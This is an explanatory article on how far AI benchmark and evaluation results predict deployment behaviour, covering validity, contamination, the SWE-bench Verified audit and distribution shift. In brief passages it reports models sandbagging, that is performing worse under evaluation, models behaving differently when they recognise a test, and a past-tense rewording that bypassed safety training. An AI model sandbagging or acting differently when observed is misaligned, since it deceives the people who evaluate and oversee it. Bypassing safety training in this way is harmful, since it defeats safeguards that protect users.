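# How Far AI Evaluation Results Carry Over to Deployment

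## What a test result claims about use

An evaluation of an AI system measures the system's performance or behaviour under conditions that the evaluator sets. The evaluator chooses inputs (such as exam questions, coding tasks or a script for a simulated customer), runs the system on them in a particular set-up, and applies a rule that turns the outputs into a score. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed inputs and a fixed scoring rule, so that different people can run it on different systems and compare the numbers. Deployment is the use of a system by real users for real purposes, inside or outside the organisation that developed it.

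A score describes how a system did on one occasion, in one set-up, such as answering 90 of 100 particular questions correctly. Almost everyone who uses a score wants to know more than that. A hospital looking at a score on medical questions wants to know how the system will do with its own patients. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the public will get it to do. Even a researcher comparing two models on a leaderboard usually means that one is better at something broader than answering those particular questions. So people use evaluation results to predict what will happen in cases nobody has tested. These predictions may well be right, but the score alone doesn't justify them.

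### Two requirements from NIST

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Two of its items address the gap between testing and use. Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation measures performance and has it "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Under MEASURE 2.5, it shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents the limitations of "the generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". Following MEASURE 2.3 brings test conditions closer to those of actual use, and the limitations documented under MEASURE 2.5 cover the differences that remain.

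Both provisions are less strict than they appear. NIST does not say how to measure "similar" in MEASURE 2.3, and two settings can match in one respect and differ greatly in another. MEASURE 2.5 refers to the conditions of development, which may differ from the test conditions. NIST also notes in the same document that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how others may use it. This makes MEASURE 2.3 hard to meet for anyone testing a general-purpose model before release.

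NIST's companion Playbook is more practical. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the US privacy group EPIC, collects the Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE 2.3, which are to measure the system before deployment in conditions similar to those expected in deployment, test it regularly in "non-optimized conditions", and record how the measurement setting differs from the deployment environment.

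NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which appear in MEASURE 2.3 or 2.5.

### Three kinds of validity

People who design psychological tests worked on this problem long before language models existed, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

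Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency that its makers say it measures. That ability or tendency, called the construct, cannot be observed directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the idea to the psychometric work of Cronbach and Meehl. A multiple-choice exam in "medical reasoning" has poor construct validity if a model can pick the right options from their wording alone.

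External validity is the degree to which a result holds in settings other than the one that produced it. For example, a test might find that a tutoring system explains fractions well to adult testers in English. That result has external validity for a primary school in Nairobi only if the system also explains fractions well to the pupils there.

Predictive validity is how well results on one test predict later results elsewhere. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the term to whether a score predicts performance in deployment. A coding benchmark has predictive validity if the assistants that score highest in March are also the ones that maintainers accept code from most often by June.

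Writers on AI don't consistently distinguish construct validity from external validity. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) treats construct validity as a matter of external validity, while Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, classify a weak correlation between benchmark scores and real-world performance as a problem of construct validity. The distinction is worth keeping because poor construct validity calls for a better test, while a test with poor external validity may be sound but need a second measurement in another setting. Realism is a separate property, since a test can seem realistic and still predict real-world performance poorly. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) uses "ecological validity" for how closely test tasks reflect real ones.

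Benchmark makers often don't check what their scores support. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of the thing measured or none at all, and a little under half had no reported construct validation, whether argument or data. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which seems too quick. A missing validation means that nobody has shown what the score supports, and a score may support some claims but not others. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) follows the measurement theorists Kane and Messick in treating validity as a property of a proposed interpretation of a score, never of the test on its own. The same result can be good evidence that a model will succeed on more questions written to the same template but poor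 evidence that it will succeed in open-ended professional work.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be once people use it. The report reviews evidence published before December 2025 and was guided by over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries.

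Test results are a limited guide to how an AI system will behave in use, for three reasons. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure (the construct problem). Second, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, because that behaviour depends on how different users interact with the system and what results from those interactions. Third, no set of tests anticipates every way a system can fail. For example, researchers have bypassed a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

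Bengio and colleagues cite two studies for the second limitation. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable counterparts. The other study, in a medical setting, found that models with strong benchmark results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

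The medical study is more relevant here than the warm-model result because its evidence comes from use. Bengio and colleagues take the warm-model result to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. It fits a narrower reading equally well. The researchers found the errors by looking for them, so a better choice of benchmark could have caught the problem before release. Neither study, nor Bengio and colleagues, estimates the general size of the gap between test results and use.

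Test results can err in either direction. Researchers find that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system is in practice. Tests can also underestimate how dangerous a system is, because models in some experiments have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

### What can differ between test and use

A test score is consistent with more than one claim about how a model will perform on other tasks. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up predicate that covers things examined before some date and found green, and things first examined later and found blue. Both descriptions fit the observations, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a model that does well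 on a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text that comes with the question, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Each explanation fits the scores, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on current case law. Adding more questions of the same sort may not show which explanation is right, so an evaluator has to vary something in the test deliberately.

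There are five main things to vary:

1. The inputs. Users ask about other matters than test writers do, and in other words. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.
2. The system's configuration. A product consists of a model plus a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and runs its steps. The product team can change any of that after the testers have finished.
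3. The people using it. Many tests have no user at all. Yet a model's accuracy on its own is not a reliable predictor of how well a person and the model do together, according to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite. In another, experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks with AI help, although the developers believed it was making them more productive. Evaluators look at this side less often: *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 papers in which technical performance figured in 83% of the evaluated works, human-centred evaluation in 30%, and the two together in 15%.
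4. The scoring rule. A test may count code as correct when it works. A software project has further standards, and Bengio and colleagues describe an agent whose working code still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it.
5. The model's own reading of the situation. A model may recognise a test as a test, with or without stating so, and behave differently because of it. The name for this recognition is evaluation awareness.

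Reynolds also wants the evaluator to match the time period. Time matters mostly because it affects the items above, as customers' questions gradually change and engineers update the tools.

Evidence about these differences tends to arrive in pieces, from separate studies by separate people, and it is tempting to lay the pieces end to end. Reynolds objects to that step in particular, and writes the objection as a formula:

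$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Two inferences can each have good enough evidence for their declared uses, while the longer inference that runs through the first and then the second does not. Suppose a benchmark study shows that a model answers new legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm then shows that its lawyers catch most errors in memos written with an AI product. Both studies can be sound without the benchmark supporting the firm's result, because the benchmark tests a bare model and the firm tests a product plus a reviewer, on different work. Calling both kinds of work "legal tasks" makes these differences easy to miss.

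Reynolds concedes that Kane's theory already has room for this requirement, and proposes checking each link by comparing the object, population, conditions, outcome and period on either side of it. Legal-research tools show why such a check is needed. Vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them. In a preregistered study, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

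### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company builds a customer-service assistant and, unusually, measures every step between its first test and real use.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The original test questions | 90% answered correctly |
| Fresh questions of the same kind | 84% answered correctly |
| The real mix of customers' questions | 78% answered correctly |
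| The real mix, with the production tools | 74% answered correctly |
| Live conversations with customers | 60% of problems solved |

In the table, the score falls 6 points with the change in the particular questions, 6 with the mix, 4 with the tools and 14 with the customers. The total drop of 30 points depends only on the first and last scores, but the size of each smaller drop depends on the order in which the company made the changes.

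To see this, take the two middle changes, and suppose customers ask about either general policy or their own accounts. Account questions make up 10% of the test and 40% of real traffic. With the test's tools, the assistant gets 86% of policy questions and 66% of account questions right. Its overall percentage is then 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 66 = 84 on the test's mix and 0.6 × 86 + 0.4 × 66 = 78 on the real mix. The production tools handle account data worse, which lowers accuracy on account questions to 56% but doesn't affect policy questions. The overall percentage falls to 0.6 × 86 + 0.4 × 56 = 74. In this order, the change in mix lowers accuracy by 6 points and the change in tools lowers it by 4.

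If the company switches the tools first instead, the score on the test's mix becomes 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 56 = 83, a loss of 1 point. Moving to the real mix then lowers it to 74, a loss of 9. Together the two changes lower the score by 10 points in either order, but the tools account for 4 of those points if the mix changes first and 1 if the tools do. The 3-point difference comes from the combination of the two changes, since bad account tools only lower the score much when many people ask about their accounts. Averaging the two orders attributes 7.5 points to the mix and 2.5 to the tools, though that split is a convention. A team deciding whether to repair the tools for its actual customers should use the 4-point figure, which measures the tools' effect on the real mix.

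A test may not even show which of two products is better in use, because their ranking can change with the mix of questions. Suppose a rival assistant gets 82% of policy questions and 80% of account questions right. On fresh questions in the test's mix, it scores 81.8%, below the first assistant's 84%. On the real mix, it scores 81.2%, above the first assistant's 78%. Binette and Reiter show that commonly used evaluation methods can produce such reversals with high probability, even when the differences in performance are large. Their remedy, adapted from guidelines for clinical trials, is to state the estimand, the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. "The assistant is 90% accurate" doesn't specify the questions or the set-up, while "correct answers on the real mix of questions, with the production tools" comes close to being an estimand.

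The last row of the table counts solved problems, while the other rows count correct answers, so the 14-point difference is not a measure of lost accuracy. If each conversation contains one question and the 74% holds in live use, at least 14 in every 100 conversations end with a correct answer but an unsolved problem. The 74% may not hold, because the first four figures all come from tests. If the assistant answers more carefully when its input looks like a test, its live accuracy will be below 74%. Part of the 14-point difference would then come from the model's behaviour, and the table does not show how much.

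## From the test questions to others of the same kind

When the company in the invented example replaced its test questions with new ones of the same kind, the assistant's score fell from 90% to 84%. Nothing else changed, so this is the smallest step from a test to real use. The score may have fallen because the original questions happened to suit the assistant, because the new ones were harder, or because the original questions, perhaps with their answers, were in the model's training data.

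### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A percentage of correct answers can stand for two quantities, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected score on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its expected score on all items similar to those in the benchmark. Both are expected scores because a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so it has some probability of getting each item right.

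The same percentage often serves as the estimate of both, but with very different uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, an evaluator runs a model ten times on each, and 80% of the 2,000 answers are correct. On a single item, the model may succeed in some runs and fail in others. If it succeeds with probability 0.9, the variance of its score on that item is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Let this within-item variance average 0.04 over the whole benchmark. The probability of success also differs from item to item, and let the variance of those probabilities be 0.12. (With right-or-wrong scoring the two variances must add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and they do.)

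An evaluator who cares only about these 200 items can ignore the between-item variance, since any repeat of the test would use the same items. Only the variation between runs remains, and it averages out over 2,000 answers:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{200\times 10}}\approx 0.0045$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is ±0.9 points.

For generalised accuracy, a repeat of the test would involve 200 different items, which might happen to be easier or harder. The between-item variance now counts, and it averages out over only 200 items, however often the model answers each one:

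$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{generalised}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.12+0.04/10}{200}}\approx 0.0249$$

That gives ±4.9 points, more than five times as wide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance this way and points out that repeated runs soon stop helping. In the example, even infinitely many runs would narrow the interval only to ±4.8 points. Narrowing it to ±0.9 points would take about 6,200 items.

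The difference matters most when someone compares two models. Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same 200 items and is about as consistent from run to run. On the fixed benchmark, its 3-point lead has an interval of about ±1.2 points, so it is clearly ahead. For new items, Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, which cancels some of the chance variation. If the correlation between their item scores is 0.5, the interval on the lead is still nearly ±5 points, so the second model may be no better on new items. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that pairs of real models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

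### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, an established tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. A simple version works with the log-odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ gets item $i$ right, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, and $u_i$ is higher for easier items. The item effect $u_i$ is called "random" because the analyst treats the items as draws from a larger collection and estimates how much easiness varies across that collection.

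To get generalised accuracy, the analyst averages the probability of success over the whole distribution of items. Using the probability for a typical item instead gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model has $\theta_m = 2$, and half of all items have an effect of +2 and half an effect of −2. The model gets 98% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right, or 74% overall, but it would get an item with an effect of zero right 88% of the time.

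The study applied this method to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to NIST, the mixed model produced much the same accuracy estimates as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions about the data, which the method offers some ways to check. The usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

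The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, the models' performance on Penguins varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Extra runs would therefore do more to make a Formal Fallacies score precise, while extra questions would do more for a Penguins score.

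### What "similar" assumes

All of these intervals rest on the assumption, which Miller states explicitly, that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. Benchmark authors instead write questions or collect them from some source, discard the ones that look faulty or too easy, and stop when they have enough. At best, "similar items" means the questions the same people would have produced if they had continued in the same way.

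The items may still not be independent. The reading test DROP asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage can get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. If the 200 items in the example came in 40 groups of five, with the same probability of success throughout each group, the interval for similar items would widen from ±4.9 to ±10.8 points.

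Statisticians can correct for clustering, but a second set of questions that turns out slightly different from the first is harder to allow for. The best-known evidence on how much that difference can matter comes from image recognition.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and for years researchers judged image classifiers by their accuracy on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, the original source, choosing ones uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images that showed a given category from grids of 48. The team mixed original ImageNet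 images into the grids to compare how often workers selected old and new images. They then chose 10,000 new images with selection frequencies close to those of the originals.

Every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about ±1 point, so chance can't explain the drop. But the order of the models hardly changed. The top model fell to third place, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

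Overfitting to the test set doesn't seem to explain the drop, though many people would have expected it to. Researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same images. If that tuning had caused the drop, the newest models, which had the most of it behind them, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concede that their data can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

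They think the new images are slightly harder. To test this, they built two more sets from the same candidate images, using different selection rules. As far as they could tell, every label in all three sets was correct.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
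| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the selection rule therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. The matching may also have been less exact than it appears from the averages, since each image's frequency could be based on as few as ten workers.

Recht and colleagues sketch how harder images could lower every score without reordering the models. If a model has skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they take its accuracy to be

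$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the mixed model above, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. If only the average difficulty $\mu$ rises, then $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ falls by the same amount for every model. The reported accuracies roughly fit: on that scale the best model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, without claiming that it is the true explanation.

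The ImageNet result suggests that an interval for generalised accuracy shows only the minimum uncertainty in a benchmark score, because it covers only the sampling error from drawing items from one population. When a careful team tried to draw new items from the same population, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, whereas sampling error would account for only ±1 point.

### Test items in the training data

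Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where public benchmarks are also available.

In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a tiny open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while the far more capable GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The tiny model's 26-point drop is clear, but the change in ranking is less certain. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about ±11.5 points, or somewhat less if the models are compared question by question.

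Even slight exposure to test questions during training can inflate a model's score. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small models on web text mixed with copies of the MATH benchmark's test set. With a single copy, the models' error on the test fell lower than the researchers estimated any amount of training on clean data could bring it. Further training on fresh data diluted the effect. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a frontier model.

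The direct way to look for contamination in a finished model is to write new questions and see whether its score falls. But the new questions may be harder, as the ImageNet rebuild shows. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took unusual care to avoid this. They had human annotators write equivalents of GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic word problems, without help from a language model. The annotators worked from three GSM8k examples and a required number of solution steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. The team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

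The new set, GSM1k, seems no harder than the original, GSM8k. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, also did about equally well on both sets.

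Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8k, including nearly every Phi and Mistral model. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorisation accounted for only part of its score.

The frontier models of the time scored almost as well on new questions of the same kind. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough that having seen the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had filtered the data for only its largest model. If they are right, exposure inflates a score only on the items a model couldn't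 have solved without it.

### New evidence from 2026

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examine whether contamination changes how models rank. They reanalysed the answers of 47 public models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, to three versions of four benchmarks: the original items, reworded items, and newly generated equivalents. The ranking on the original items correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on the reworded items and at 0.972 with the ranking on the new ones. In a simulation, the order changed little until half of the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half of the items. In 95% of the real cases, the advantage was at most 3.5 points.

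Xiao and Cheng also show why rewording is a poor substitute for new items. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, rewording made the questions harder, and even models that hadn't trained on the test questions lost about 21 points. The rewording check also missed models that the original researchers had deliberately trained on the reworded questions, but the newly generated items detected them.

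*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models lost an average of 7.0 points on 100 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU when the wording became more indirect, and 19.8 points on the law and ethics questions. These results call for caution because all six models are newer than MMLU and may have seen its questions in training. The study had no model that couldn't have seen them, so it couldn't measure how much harder the indirect wording was in itself.

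Xiao and Cheng's reassuring result concerns older models with similar levels of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines newer models with much more uneven contamination. It covers four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not further trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval this way, including one with a typing error from the original.

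When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately harsh. It cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, although a model that can recite a problem may well be able to solve others like it. The adjusted scores show how much of a model's original score came from items it reproduced, which are not reliable evidence of ability. New items would be needed to measure its accuracy on other problems of the same kind.

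### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code to pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers had screened out faulty problems from an earlier version. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

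OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for things that were not in the description. One set of tests, for example, requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

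The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, which are more likely than the rest to be faulty. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If those were impossible to solve, no model could honestly score above about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models still solved problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The two defects reinforce each other here, because a faulty test requires information missing from the problem, which a model trained on the project's later history may have.

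To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem and had it question three models about the problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in at least some cases. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so the audit shows that exposure happened but not how extensive it was. The research group Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

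The tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a language model to write additional tests for 251 of the 500 problems, aimed at wrong solutions that passed the existing tests. The scores of the top five coding agents fell by an average of 14.56 points, and the leader dropped to fifth place. One step in the method is meant to keep the new tests from requiring the details of the original fix. Where that step fails, the new tests would have the same fault that OpenAI found in the old ones.

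Comparing a model's scores on an older and a newer benchmark can show how much of the older score came from exposure to the test questions only if the two benchmarks are equally difficult. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and zero on the newer DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. VentureBeat suggests that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier problems, but the gap could also arise if DeepSWE's problems are much harder.

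*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a closer comparison, using 89 DeepSWE tasks and modified versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modifications may have made the tasks harder. As long as they did not make them easier, these drops are an upper estimate of how much familiarity with the original tasks raised the scores. Other signs suggest that Kimi had been exposed to some test material. On a different benchmark, it stated rules from the hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One of these rules concerns the vocal ranges in a piece of choral music, which a model might also have learned from ordinary music theory.

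Keeping the questions private reduces the risk that a model has seen them before the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme called AITE, whose datasets model developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send them there. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, so they set aside a few extra problems that they never sent, in case the others leaked.

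## When real inputs differ from test inputs

The invented company's score fell again, from 84% to 78%, on the real mix of questions, which has more of the account questions that the assistant handles badly. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between test and deployment in the mix of inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ stand for an input and $y$ for the correct output. Each setting has a joint distribution $p(x,y)$, the probability of meeting each pair, which splits in two ways:

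$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The extra account questions are an example, since each question still has the same answer.

In label shift, the frequencies of outcomes, $p(y)$, change, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose a filter catches 90% of requests for help with fraud and wrongly flags 10% of innocent requests. If half of the test requests are fraudulent, 90% of the flags are correct. If only 1 in 100 real requests is fraudulent, 10,000 requests produce 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 8% of the flags are correct. The filter's accuracy is 90% in both settings, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss the change.

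The correct output for a given input can also change. This is called concept shift, a change in $p(y\mid x)$. Say the company cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. A customer who asks whether they can return shoes after three weeks should now be told no instead of yes. Monitoring the incoming questions won't reveal this, because they haven't changed, so someone has to check the answers.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. In a flu outbreak, more patients have flu, so the mix of symptoms at clinics changes too, and a new strain may change which symptoms indicate flu.

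### A bound on the error in a new setting

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked out how much a classifier's error can grow between a source setting with many labelled examples and a target setting with few. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail that then has to sort a new user's. For an evaluator, the test is the source and deployment is the target.

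For a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers, and leaving sampling error aside for the moment, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target.

The middle term measures how far apart the two input distributions, $D_S$ and $D_T$, are. The class $\mathcal H$ contains the models under consideration, such as all possible settings of one network's weights. Any two of these models disagree at one rate on source inputs and possibly another on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair in $\mathcal H$. Computing disagreement doesn't require the correct answers, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate this term.

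The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one model in the class can reach.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best single model. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the result, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s errors on the source and target.

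An extreme case shows why the bound needs $\lambda$. Suppose two people receive identical mail, so the divergence is zero, but 30% of it is newsletters that one of them considers spam and the other wants to read. Any filter must misjudge each newsletter for one of them, which makes $\lambda$ 30%. A filter that is perfect for the first person gets 30% of the second person's mail wrong, which is the most the bound allows.

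Ben-David and colleagues also give a practical way to estimate this kind of divergence, which is to train a classifier to tell source inputs (here, test inputs) from target inputs (real ones). Half the divergence is then roughly one minus the sum of the classifier's two error rates. If the classifier mistakes 30% of test inputs for real ones and 30% of real inputs for test ones, half the divergence is about 0.4. If it does no better than guessing, the estimate is zero. A poor classifier will make the two settings look closer than they are.

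Even so, the bound rarely gives a usable number. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that estimating $\lambda$ usually takes at least some labelled target data. An evaluator with enough labelled examples from deployment can measure the error directly.

The divergence is also a problem because it depends on the worst pair of models in the class. Suppose real users type in lower case but the test inputs are not in lower case. A large class will contain two models that disagree on lower-case text and agree on everything else. Half the divergence is then close to 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, even if capitalization has no effect on the model being evaluated.

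Sampling error adds more slack. With $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each setting, the full bound includes the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way) and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With a VC dimension of 1,000, tiny by the standards of modern networks, and a million inputs from each setting, this term alone comes to 68 percentage points at 95% confidence.

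The bound is more useful as a list of conditions that must hold for a test score to carry over. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) interprets it to mean that a classifier will generalise less well to the target as the divergence and the joint error grow. A user who knows that the real inputs resemble the test inputs, and that the same answers are still correct, has good reason to trust a test score, but can't use the theory to work out how much to lower it.

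### Reweighting a test score

An evaluator who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can often give a much tighter estimate than a worst-case bound. Suppose a test contains 800 routine inputs and 200 hard ones, and the system gets 95% of the routine inputs and 60% of the hard ones right. Its test score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. If half of the inputs in deployment are hard and the system does as well as before on each type, its score will be 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%.

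Importance weighting does the same calculation item by item, which helps when there are many types of input. Each item gets a weight equal to its type's share of deployment divided by its share of the test:

$$w_{\text{routine}}=\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.625,\qquad w_{\text{hard}}=\frac{0.5}{0.2}=2.5$$

The weighted average of the 1,000 results is again 77.5%.

The corrected score is less precise than the original, because it leans heavily on the 200 hard items. A common way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative:

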